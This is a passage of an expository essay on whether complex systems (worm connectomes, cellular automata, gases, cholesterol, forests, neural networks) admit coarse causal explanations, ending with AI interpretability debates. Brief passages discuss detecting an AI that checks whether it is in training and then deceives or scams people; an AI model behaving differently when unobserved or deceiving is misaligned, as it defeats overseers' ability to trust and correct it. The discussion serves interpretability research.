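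The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes how Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton stimulated worm neurons one at a time, recorded the effects on the other neurons and averaged the results from 113 worms. Some neurons responded even though they were not wired to the stimulated cell, probably because neurons also release signalling molecules called neuropeptides. These responses decreased in mutants that could not release neuropeptides.

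*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compared these measurements with the wiring of 188 neurons in the worm's head. Sorting the neurons by wiring gave 20 groups, while sorting them by which neurons respond to which gave six. The two groupings scored 0.105 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The clear exception to this low agreement was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system and formed its own group both times.

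The wiring diagram does constrain how signals travel, but researchers needed interventions to learn how it does so. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Matthew Creamer and others in the Princeton group built a model in which one neuron can affect another directly only where the diagram shows a synapse. They set the connection strengths by fitting the model to stimulation experiments, then stimulated neurons in the model and compared the effects with those in worms not used for fitting. The model reached 92 per cent of the accuracy possible given how reproducible the responses are. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that are not in the diagram did not help. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the group, told The Transmitter that the work is evidence of a causal link between wiring and activity, but that the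 source of the causality remains hidden inside the model.

Predicting behaviour is harder. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) modelled 15 neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. They took the connections from the diagram and estimated the synapse strengths from recordings. The simulated neurons switch between the two states at seemingly random times, much as real ones do. However, the model receives recorded activity from 112 other neurons as input, and Morrison and Young tuned its speed so that the switching is as fast as in real worms.

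Other work shows why wiring alone is unlikely to explain behaviour. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* reports on a study that followed one behaviour in worms from a smell to the resulting movement. Without the chemical tyramine, the worms got stuck in reverse or failed to make the turn they had planned, and a wiring diagram does not show when tyramine is present. According to MIT News, about 30 per cent of the neurons that encode behaviour can change which behaviour they encode. Naming such a neuron after one behaviour would repeat the mistake of the "Donkey Kong transistor". *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* notes that some features of the wiring predict function well, particularly in movement circuits, but describes the overall relation between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

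A wiring diagram can work well when researchers already know what some of the parts do. The review *Connectomes* gives an example from the fruit fly. Researchers noticed that eight neurons connect to the giant fibre neurons, which belong to the fly's escape circuit, and predicted that the eight would influence escape. When they stimulated the eight with light, the giant fibres became more excitable.

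Realistic behaviour, however, is poor evidence that a model has the right causes. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly. They fed signals from the fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The fly walked very realistically, but Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's wiring, because all the learning took place in the artificial network. In *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, Nichele (2026) found that randomised networks often beat the worm's wiring on computing tasks. Neither result conflicts with the failure of shuffled wiring in the Princeton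 model, because that model had to reproduce the effects of stimulating particular neurons in a worm.

### The four questions

1. Does the explanation match the system's outputs? The chip's simulation does, but none of the borrowed methods produced anything that could run a game. For the worm, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes models trained on recordings from 284 animals that predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead, with no link to behaviour.
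2. Does it predict interventions? The lesion results record interventions that Jonas and Kording had already made and are unlikely to carry over to a fourth game. The engineers' explanation covers programs that nobody has written yet. Models of the worm now predict the effects of stimulating single neurons, though mostly on other neurons rather than on what the worm does.
3. Do incompatible rivals do as well? Yes, if the evidence is only behaviour. Haspel and colleagues point out that many different combinations of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour, which is why they want to stimulate every cell.
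4. How much behaviour does it leave out? Jonas and Kording's data contain no response to a player. Morrison and Young leave out most motor neurons, as well as every signal that their 15 neurons send back to the other 112.

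## Cellular automata that cannot be shortcut but obey simpler laws

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change together, one step at a time, according to a fixed rule. In the elementary kind, each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and its next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, so a rule specifies eight next values, one for each pattern, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Anyone can learn the complete rule for one of these systems in a minute, whereas biologists still lack much of what they would need to know about a worm's neurons.

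Each rule takes its number from its eight answers, read as a binary number:

| Cell and its neighbours now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 128 is easy to predict. A cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 a step earlier, so every run of 1s loses a cell from each end at each step. Finding a cell's value after a million steps doesn't require running the rule. The cell will be 1 if the 2,000,001 cells centred on it were all 1 at the start, and 0 otherwise.

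Nobody knows a shortcut like this for rule 30. Starting from a single 1, it produces a triangle whose middle column looks like a series of coin tosses. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem, nobody has yet proved whether that column ever repeats.

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes. Class 1 automata settle into a steady state, class 2 automata repeat or form nested patterns, class 3 automata look random, and class 4 automata produce small structures that move about and interact in complicated ways. Wolfram proposed that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find their state after a given number of steps much faster than running every step. He also suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this is why scientists struggle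 to model complex systems.

Wolfram based his proposal on experiments, and for most rules there is still no proof. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) calls rule 30 "almost certainly" irreducible, although it finds patches of regular structure in the rule's output. The evidence for rule 110 is stronger, because Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. A shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore be a shortcut for every computation, which is why researchers count rule 110 as irreducible.

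Irreducibility is hard to define exactly because different computers take different amounts of time over the same calculation. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proposed a formal definition in which a system is irreducible if nobody can compute its nth state without following the same path as a simulation. They proved that no other method can be faster than simulating such a system.

### From irreducible rules to AI

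In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), Wolfram extended his claim to trained systems. He built grids in which each position followed either rule 4 or rule 146, then changed the rule at random positions and kept the changes that didn't make the result worse. He wanted a pattern that would grow from a single 1 and die out after exactly 50 steps. The procedure succeeded repeatedly, with a different grid each time, and most of the grids seemed to work by a complicated accident. A person can reach the same goal by putting one rule in the right place, but random changes don't normally find that solution.

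He concluded that training a neural network likewise selects whatever complicated process happens to work. People can trace every step of this process, but shouldn't expect a "general narrative explanation". He thinks making networks understandable would take away much of their power, but accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", where simpler laws hold. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models by a different argument, but still recommends research into local causes.

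Wolfram inferred that his grids were irreducible largely from how disordered they looked, and he did not prove it. A system can look disordered and still obey a very simple law, as does rule 146, one of the two rules he used.

Peter S. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, applied irreducibility to AI safety. He expected future AI systems with general abilities to resemble biological systems more than engineered ones. Ecologists have argued that ecosystems such as forests are often irreducible, and he thought the interaction between such an AI and its environment plausibly would be too. The most efficient way to learn what the AI would do in an environment would then be to run it in that exact environment, and studying its internal data would provide no shortcut. He concluded that fine-grained interpretation, such as tracing the circuits that carry out particular behaviours,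 would probably be intractable in the time available.

Park made an exception for coarse models, which he thought could make reliable predictions of limited scope. His example from biology is Fisher's principle, which correctly predicts that most sexually reproducing species have equal numbers of male and female offspring, but predicts little else about them.

In the comments, a reader named Erik replied that coarse predictions might be the ones that matter, and that knowing facts about an AI's internals might let people make them with little computation. Someone who knew roughly how the chess program AlphaZero worked could predict that it would win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Researchers might similarly find a computation that checks whether an AI is still in training. If they changed the result of that check and the AI began to scam simulated people, they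 would have learned something important without predicting its every action.

Park answered that researchers would need a lot of luck to find such a computation quickly. He expected that an intention to deceive would be spread across fine details of the network, even if it was obvious in behaviour. He also doubted that predictions based on internal data would hold in untested environments. Another reader, Beth, pointed out that people predict one another quite well from goals and habits. Park agreed, and said his main point was that it is hard to identify someone's intentions by looking at their brain.

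If coarse predictions are possible, they may well be hard to get from the inside of a network, but irreducibility doesn't show that they are. We need other evidence to decide that, and some of it suggests the task is easier for neural networks than for brains, since researchers can read and change every number in a network.

Irreducibility also limits prediction rather than explanation after the fact. The ecologists Park quotes say that people can often explain the behaviour of complex ecosystems in hindsight. With an automaton, anyone can change a cell, run the rule again and see what difference the change made. Irreducibility only prevents them from getting the same detail much faster than by running the rule.

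### Run first or simplify first

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), looked for simpler laws in all 256 elementary automata. Their method was coarse-graining, which means grouping many detailed states into fewer broad ones and seeking a law for the broad ones. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a function P to replace each block with a single value. They then looked for a simpler rule B that could predict the new row of values without any further information about the cells. If A is the original rule and a is any row, the condition is

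P(Aᵀ(a)) = B(P(a)).

On the left, we run the detailed rule for T steps and then group the cells. On the right, we group the cells first and then run the simpler rule for one step. The two results must be identical for every possible row. Israeli and Goldenfeld always set T equal to N, the number of cells in a block.

Rule 146 belongs to class 3 and looks random. Its row can be divided into blocks of three cells, where a block has the value 1 if all three cells are 1 and 0 otherwise, so seven of the eight possible blocks count as 0.

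Now suppose three neighbouring cells have just become 1. Their values depended on five cells in the previous row, which we can call a, b, c, d and e. Rule 146 produces a 1 only from 111, 100 or 001, so abc, bcd and cde must each have been one of those patterns.

- If abc was 100, then bcd began with 00 and must have been 001. This means that cde began with 01, but no pattern beginning with 01 produces a 1.
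- If abc was 001, then bcd began with 01, so it could not have produced a 1.
- If abc was 111, then bcd began with 11 and must have been 111, and so must cde.

Three adjacent 1s can therefore come only from five adjacent 1s, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. Conversely, nine adjacent 1s always leave at least seven after one step, then five, then three. A block and its two neighbours contain exactly nine cells, so a block has the value 1 after three steps if and only if it and both its neighbours had the value 1 at the start, which is rule 128.

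There is thus a shortcut for predicting the blocks, though there seems to be none for predicting the cells. To find out by simulation whether a block will be all 1s after three million steps, a computer would have to update about nine trillion cells. With the coarse law, it only has to check whether the 2,000,001 blocks centred on that one were all 1s at the start.

The law leaves out details that can have large effects. Replacing one mixed block with another can change rule 146's run over an ever wider area, but the coarse rows stay identical forever. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found groupings that leave out only details with no lasting effect. These simplify rule 146 far less. With blocks of six cells, they reduce 64 patterns to 62.

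### What the successes amount to

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 they failed to coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them that swap left with right or 0 with 1. Rule 154 is in class 2, so a rule with simple-looking behaviour can still be hard to coarse-grain.

They did not know whether the 16 had no coarse law or their search had too little computing power to find one. There are only 254 ways to sort blocks of three into 0s and 1s (excluding the two that give every block the same value), but about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to sort blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, 2020) searched all of these on a laptop, using a method that rejects bad groupings early. None of the 16 reduced to any elementary rule, and it is still unknown whether they can be coarse-grained at all. So even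 for a system with eight lines of instructions, finding a simpler law or ruling one out can be very hard.

The figure of 240 also includes some very weak laws. Rule 110 reduces to only one kind of elementary rule that is easy to predict, represented by rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in a single step. The reduction maps the five-cell block 01010 to 1 and every other five-cell block to 0. It works because rule 110 can never produce 01010. Under rule 110, a 1 with a 0 on each side can come only from 11100. The block 01010 contains two such 1s, which share the 0 between them. That 0 would have to come from 100 for the first 1 and from 111 for the second, which is impossible.

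Many rules have a reduction of this sort. Wolfram Science's *Surjectivity and injectivity* states that exactly 30 elementary rules allow every state to arise from an earlier one. Each of the other 226 has some block that never arises, so it reduces to rule 0 if the blocks are large enough. Some of these, like rule 146, also have better laws. But all 16 failures are among the 30, so only 14 of the 240 successes needed more than a missing block.

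The reduction of rule 110 shows that people can learn something about an irreducible system's future without running it, because we know that 01010 will be absent after a trillion steps. To answer Park, Erik needs the stronger claim that people can learn anything they care about with little computation, and the automata offer limited support for it. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every grouping they could and kept whatever worked, but AI researchers start with a question, such as whether a model is deceptive, and need a grouping that answers it.

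*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), by Israeli and Goldenfeld, gives a less trivial example from outside the elementary rules, an automaton with 14 cell values that, like rule 110, can carry out any computation. Its inventors had left part of its rule unspecified, so Israeli and Goldenfeld had cells keep their values in those cases. When cells are grouped in blocks of two, the completed automaton has a coarse law under which every block keeps its value forever. This law correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else. Unlike rule 0, it gives different predictions for different starting rows.

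They also argue that coarse laws should become common at large scales. A table of what happens to blocks of N cells has 8ᴺ entries, but a short program can generate all of them from the original eight, so the table must have many regularities. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules could be reduced to two values, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen rules for cells with four values. This is good evidence that the regularities help. They have not proved that nearly every automaton has a coarse law, however, and such a proof would not show that the laws are useful.

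A good choice of variables can make a different question easy without making the original one any easier. Cook's proof about rule 110, for example, holds whichever blocks are chosen. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) therefore goes too far in the other direction when it argues that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables, like trying to predict how a gas behaves by tracking each molecule.

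### A surrogate that is also a causal law

Rule 128 is both a surrogate for rule 146 and a causal law. Suppose three neighbouring blocks are 111, 101 and 111. Rule 128 predicts that the middle block will not be 111 three steps later. If somebody changes the block's 0 to a 1, rule 128 correctly predicts that the block will be 111 three steps later. On Woodward's theory, the block's value is therefore a cause of its later value, and rule 128 correctly describes how the later value depends on it.

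The law predicts the effects of interventions because Israeli and Goldenfeld required it to match the automaton from every possible starting row, including one that somebody has just edited. The bank's decision tree only had to match past decisions, so it was not guaranteed to predict what an intervention would do.

The same requirement makes interventions on blocks unambiguous. There are seven ways to change a block from 1 to 0, and if they affected later blocks differently, setting a block to 0 would have no single effect. Under the coarse law, they all have the same effect. Neural network researchers use a related condition, causal abstraction, which requires interventions on a simple algorithm to match interventions on the network.

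Someone who wants to know why a block is all 1s learns more from the coarse law than from a list of cells, because the law separates the changes that would have mattered from those that wouldn't. For example, changing 101 to 100 can affect many later cells without affecting whether any later block is all 1s. This is a reply to the objection that only the cells cause anything and the blocks just summarise them.

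The law for rule 110, by contrast, is exact but identifies no causes among the blocks, because intervening on a block never changes the later value of any block. Whatever anyone does to the row, no block will be 01010 five steps later.

The law for rule 146 holds however someone changes the row, but it can fail if they change the rule. In one of Wolfram's mixed grids, a cell that follows rule 4 might sit between two that follow rule 146. Rule 4 produces a 1 only from 010, so if the row around those cells is 00100, all three become 1. Under rule 146 alone, three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s, but here they come from a single 1. A simple law for the components of a trained system may therefore fail for the system that training assembles from them, so Wolfram's pessimism is still partly justified.

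### The four questions

1. Does the explanation match the system's outputs? Rule 128 matches the blocks of rule 146 perfectly, from any starting row and for any number of coarse steps. It makes no attempt to match the individual cells.
2. Does it predict interventions? Yes, if they are changes to the row. For rule 110, the prediction is always that the intervention will make no difference to the blocks.
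3. Do incompatible rivals do as well? Only on weak evidence. If each cell starts as the toss of a fair coin, a rival law that every block becomes 0 will be right about 511 of every 512 blocks after three steps, on average. Writing nine 1s across three neighbouring blocks refutes it. The different exact laws that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for rule 146 are not incompatible, because they describe the same runs in more or less detail.
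4. How much behaviour does it leave out? Nearly all of it, in a typical run of rule 146. From a random start, about one block in eight is all 1s at first, one in 512 after three steps and one in 32,768 after six. From then on, the law says little more than that almost every block contains a 0, while the cells go on producing the apparently random patterns that made the rule look irreducible.

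## A gas, blood cholesterol and a forest

Israeli and Goldenfeld could check a coarse law against every possible row of cells. Scientists who study natural systems can rarely be so thorough, but they still rely on macro-variables such as temperature, total cholesterol or the share of oaks in a forest. Some of these are real causes, and others are only convenient summaries.

Temperature is a real cause of a gas's pressure. One mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) in a sealed 24.8-litre container at 300 K has a pressure of about 100 kPa. This follows from the ideal gas law, P = nRT/V, where P is the pressure, n the number of moles, T the temperature, V the volume and R a constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin). Heating the container to 330 K raises the pressure by a tenth, to about 110 kPa.

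The molecules of a gas at 330 K can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and heating the gas with a flame would produce a different arrangement from heating it with an electric coil. The pressure is the same in both cases because it is the combined effect of a vast number of collisions with the walls, and almost every arrangement gives the same total.

The gas law has exceptions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes setting a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. The pressure on the walls near the hot corner would briefly be higher than the law predicts. But physicists apply the law only to a gas that has settled, and a gas in a closed container soon settles by itself.

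### Two ways to change total cholesterol

Blood contains two main kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, invented a population in which the risks are as follows:

| LDL | HDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 80% |
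| Low | High | Medium | 10% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In this population, 40 per cent of people have high LDL and, independently, 20 per cent have high HDL. The average risk is therefore 48 per cent, and the risk among people with medium total cholesterol is 61 per cent. But a doctor who sets someone's total to medium gives that person a risk of either 80 or 10 per cent, depending on whether she changes LDL or HDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous.

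A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If everyone in the trial follows a diet that raises HDL and lowers LDL, the result will be 10 per cent, and the data will not show that another diet with the same total cholesterol would have given 80 per cent. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in real diet experiments, some of which found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite. To find out whether a macro-variable is a cause, researchers therefore have to set it to the same value in several different ways.

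Spirtes and Scheines also give a version in which total cholesterol is a cause. The risk is now 10 per cent for a low total, 30 per cent for a medium total whichever kind is high, and 80 per cent for a high total, so the doctor no longer needs to know which kind she is changing.

The general condition, which the blocks of rule 146 also meet, is that all the ways of setting the macro-variable to a given value must have the same effect. In symbols, let C be the macro-variable, E the effect, and x₁ and x₂ any two detailed states. Then

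if C(x₁) = C(x₂), then P(E | do(x₁)) = P(E | do(x₂)).

Woodward's requirement still applies, so some change in C must change E. Temperature meets both requirements for the pressure of a settled gas. Total cholesterol in the first version fails the condition above.

A macro-variable can meet the condition for one effect and fail it for another. Spirtes and Scheines include a second disease, which affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of everyone else. Total cholesterol has no definite effect on this second disease, even in the version of the example where it has a definite effect on heart disease. Whether the condition is met also depends on how precisely we describe the effect. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, point out that predicting exactly where a football will cross the goal line takes a precise description of the kick, while a rough description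 is enough to predict whether it will go left or right.

Rubenstein and colleagues state a similar condition for whole models. Let τ be the function that summarises detailed states, and ω the function that matches each detailed intervention i to an intervention on the simple model. The simple model is consistent with the detailed one if, for every i on an agreed list,

τ(P_X^do(i)) = P_Y^do(ω(i)).

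On the left, we intervene on the detailed system X and then summarise the result. On the right, we make the matching intervention on the simple model Y. This resembles Israeli and Goldenfeld's equation for automata, with interventions in place of time steps. With the agreed list, a physicist can include ordinary heating and exclude the superheated corner.

### Finding macro-variables, and doubts about them

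Researchers can also use the condition to search for macro-variables. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) simulated 100 neurons that responded to images. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire in a single pulse, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The other half often fired in a rhythm too, but for reasons unrelated to the images.

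Their algorithm received 10,000 images and the responses, with the neurons in shuffled order. It grouped images by their effects rather than their appearance, and grouped responses by the images that produced them. It recovered the right variables (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both or neither) and ignored the irrelevant rhythm. Jonas and Kording's methods had no such way to discover which variables mattered in the microprocessor. But the simulation was an easy test, because the researchers had built simple causes into it and chosen images that contained them.

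*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) is more pessimistic and suggests that the macro-variables of everyday life often fail even weak versions of the condition. Suppose X₁ affects Y₁, Y₂ affects X₂, and someone studies only the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Changing the average X through X₁ changes the average Y, but changing the average Y through Y₂ also changes the average X, so even the direction of causation between the averages depends on what the experimenter can change.

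Eberhardt and Lee accept that requiring perfect agreement is too strict, and would group states whose effects are very similar. This seems right, but it makes being a macro-level cause a matter of degree. Total cholesterol in the first version falls short of perfect agreement by 70 percentage points, which is more than any reasonable tolerance would allow.

### Why a forest is not like a gas

*The limits to prediction in ecological systems* (Beckage, Gross and Kauffman, 2011), which Park relied on for his claim about ecosystems, compares the mix of species in a forest to the pressure of a gas. When an old tree falls, it may be impossible to predict which species will fill the gap. The overall mix of species can still be roughly predictable, because it averages over many gaps.

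They doubt that the comparison goes very far. They describe most ecosystems as "small-to-middle-number systems", which have too many parts for anyone to track and too few for averages to be reliable. If parts vary independently, the typical random variation in their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of parts. This is about one part in 10¹² for a mole of gas but one part in 100 for 10,000 trees. Trees also don't vary independently, because each one spends its life competing with the same few neighbours, whereas a gas molecule soon mixes with all the others.

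The share of oaks in a forest is therefore more like total cholesterol than like temperature. Suppose foresters reduce that share from 40 to 30 per cent. If they fell scattered oaks, seedlings that tolerate shade will probably fill the small gaps. If they clear a single stand, species that need full light, such as birch, may take over. Someone who knows only the new percentage can't tell which will happen.

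Beckage and colleagues go further and argue that many ecosystems are computationally irreducible, for three reasons. Ecologists can't list in advance which features of a new environment will matter to a species. Each added species multiplies the possible interactions. And living things create new opportunities, as the first trees did for animals that live in trees. These are good reasons to expect prediction to be hard, but they don't prove irreducibility. Beckage and colleagues themselves distinguish how well the best possible model would predict an ecosystem from how well current models do, and say that the two are hard to tell apart.

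Still, past results give some reason for pessimism. Ecologists have tried to predict which introduced species will become invasive, but according to Beckage and colleagues, they have mostly explained invasions that had already happened.

An explanation in hindsight can be causal. Suppose an imported shrub spreads through a wood, and ecologists conclude that it did so because a cold spring had killed the moths whose caterpillars eat it. This implies that the shrub would have spread less if the moths had survived. The ecologists could test that by putting caterpillars on the shrub in some fenced plots and not in others. To predict the spread, they would have had to know in advance which of a thousand possible events would matter. But hindsight also makes it easy to invent a plausible story, and the moth explanation is only a hypothesis until it is tested.

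Ecologists may also be able to predict more than this suggests. In *Ecological Complexity*, Elliott-Graves (2023) agrees that prediction and generalisation are hard, and blames "causal heterogeneity", meaning that ecosystems behave differently at different places and times. She argues that ecologists have the tools to overcome this. Where causes vary, a correct explanation of one wood may not apply to the next.

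### What emergence adds

Temperature, pressure and the mix of species in a forest often serve as examples of emergent properties. An emergent property belongs to a whole but not to any one of its parts, and is hard to derive from the parts. People disagree about what follows from calling a property emergent.

The slogan of the modern debate comes from the title of the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay, *More Is Different*. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the basic laws of physics, but denied that people could start from those laws and reconstruct the rest of science. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) take "different" to mean new coarse variables and rules that let scientists ignore most of the microscopic detail.

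Robert Laughlin and David Pines developed this view in *The Theory of Everything* (2000). They wrote that physicists know the equation that governs ordinary matter, but that no computer will ever solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. Yet some properties of large samples are extremely exact. In the quantum Hall effect, the electrical resistance of a thin layer in a strong magnetic field takes values that depend only on constants of nature, even if the sample contains impurities. Laughlin and Pines attributed this to organising principles that hold regardless of microscopic details. Where they are right, macro-variables easily meet the condition that total cholesterol did not meet.

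The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules, but people can derive it only by simulation. This idea is close to irreducibility, and concerns how people find out about a property rather than what the property does. The pressure of a gas is not weakly emergent, because people can find it with a short calculation, but it can still burst a container.

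Another philosopher, Jaegwon Kim, argued that macro-variables may have nothing left to cause. He was writing about mental states, but his exclusion argument can be put in terms of a gas:

1. The motions of the molecules fix the temperature.
2. Those motions are already enough to cause the later pressure.
3. The pressure does not have two separate, sufficient causes, like a man whom two bullets hit at once.
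4. So the temperature causes nothing unless it is the same thing as the motions.

Many philosophers would say that temperature is the same thing as the average energy of the molecules' motion and, if so, it still has effects. The argument is stronger against beliefs and desires, which many different physical states could produce.

On Woodward's theory, the two causes do not compete, because changing the temperature would change the pressure even if there is also a more detailed account of the molecules. Stephen Yablo adds that the better cause is the one proportional to its effect. His example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a scarlet triangle, but it would have pecked at a crimson one too, so it pecks because the triangle is red rather than because it is scarlet. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, similarly argues that the temperature of a room causes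 a thermostat to read 20°C. The exact state of the air particles is not necessary, because many other states would have given the same reading.

Michael Baumgartner objected that Woodward's definition rules this out. A clean intervention on temperature must affect pressure only through temperature, but heating a gas also changes the motions of its molecules, and these affect the pressure. Woodward responded by amending the definition so that whatever makes up a variable does not count as a separate route. The amendment is reasonable because nobody could change the temperature while holding every molecule's motion fixed, so no experiment could separate their effects on pressure.

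The replies to Kim do not show that every macro-variable is a cause. Total cholesterol may have no definite effect on heart disease because LDL and HDL have opposite effects. That would be true even if Kim's argument were wrong.

### Measuring causal emergence

In 2013, Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a way to measure when a macro-variable is a better cause than the details. Their theory of causal emergence starts from a table of the probabilities of each transition between a system's states. In one of Hoel's examples, a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, and the eighth always leads back to itself.

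An experimenter who sets this system to a particular state learns little about what will happen next. If she treats the first seven states as one, each of the two resulting states leads to itself with certainty. Hoel used effective information, the number of bits that a randomly chosen intervention gives about its effect. Grouping the states raises this from just over half a bit to one bit.

Grouping the seven states is harmless because they all have the same effects. But Eberhardt and Lee found that the theory also groups states with different effects. In one example, state A leads to state C with probability 0.2 and state B leads to C with probability 0.1. Merging A and B raises the effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so the theory selects the merged version. The merged state then leads to C with probability 0.15, which is wrong for both A and B. The equivalent for total cholesterol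 would be to average risks of 80 and 10 per cent and report a 45 per cent risk for a medium total.

Eberhardt and Lee also gave an example in which a two-state description scores best under the theory when an investigator looks at the system after every step, but a three-state description scores best when she looks after every second step. The two-state description is exactly right in both cases, so the score can depend on how often the investigator looks even when the coarse law does not.

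Hoel admits in *Now published*, a post announcing the new version of the theory, that the original mathematics had gaps. The new version scores each level of description on how certain the effect is given the cause and how distinct the effects of different causes are. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the score is their sum minus 1. For the eight-state system, the score rises from 0.18 to 1 when the seven states are merged. Hoel now credits each level for what it adds to the levels below it instead of picking a single best level, so higher levels do not exclude lower ones.

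Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, applied this to every possible grouping of the states in some small systems. Five states can be grouped in 52 ways, and eight states in 4,140. In their five-state example, only five groupings added anything. The grouping that added the most sorted the states into a source, a cycle and a pair of end points, which is how a person would probably describe the system.

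They write that earlier mathematical criticisms do not apply to the new version. Hoel can answer the complaint that the original theory worked only if every intervention was equally likely, because the new score can detect emergence without that assumption. But the complaint about merging unlike states still applies. With the same averages as before, merging A and B raises the new score from 0.43 to 0.68, a much larger gain than under the old measure. In his own paper, Hoel discarded groupings whose behaviour was inconsistent with the detailed system, a check that might have excluded this one. Jansma and Hoel dropped that check, saying it made no significant difference to their results.

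By this score, an isolated gas that follows Newton's laws shows no causal emergence. Each exact state of the gas leads to exactly one later state, and no two states lead to the same one, so the molecular description already has the maximum score of 1 and temperature cannot raise it. Yet *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) calls statistical mechanics, the theory that derives temperature and pressure from molecules, a typical case of causal emergence. Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes in systems with such laws, but replies that few causal models in science are like this. Temperature passes the test of intervention however physicists model the molecules, so the test is a better guide than the score to whether a macro-variable is a cause.

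*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) separates the two issues. It requires a grouping's coarse states to follow their own law and to replace the detailed states well enough, and it treats Hoel's score as one optional addition.

### From weather and psychology to AI

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should begin with the high-level properties of AI models instead of individual neurons and circuits. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing every molecule, they write, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. They consider large AI models complex systems too, with countless weak, nonlinear connections. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that models are too large for any short explanation.

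They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to characteristics such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. In support, they note that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

The analogy with weather supports higher-level causes rather than surrogates. The rule "it will rain when the barometer's needle falls" is a surrogate, since pushing the needle down won't bring rain. Meteorologists, by contrast, explain a storm by temperature, air pressure and moisture, and their models can estimate how the storm would have differed over a cooler sea. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not claim that AI allows only surrogates, because strengthening a pattern of activity is an intervention on a macro-variable.

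The analogy can't show that neural networks have macro-variables as good as temperature. Averages work for a gas because its molecules are alike and mix freely. Training adjusts each weight of a network separately, so in this respect a network is more like a forest. Psychology is also a less encouraging example than weather. Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute a driver's choice of one parking space over the next to countless subconscious factors, and mention that drivers often can't explain such choices. If they are right, some human behaviour may have no short causal explanation at any level.

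Researchers can run the cholesterol test much more easily on a network than on a forest. Suppose a certain pattern of activity is stronger when a model gives honest answers. Researchers could strengthen it in an early layer, in a late layer or by further training. If all three make the model equally honest, the strength of the pattern is a macro-variable like temperature. If one makes the model honest and another only makes it sound sincere, the strength of the pattern is like total cholesterol. Success with one method can't distinguish these cases, just as a trial of one diet can't show whether every way of lowering total cholesterol has the same effect.

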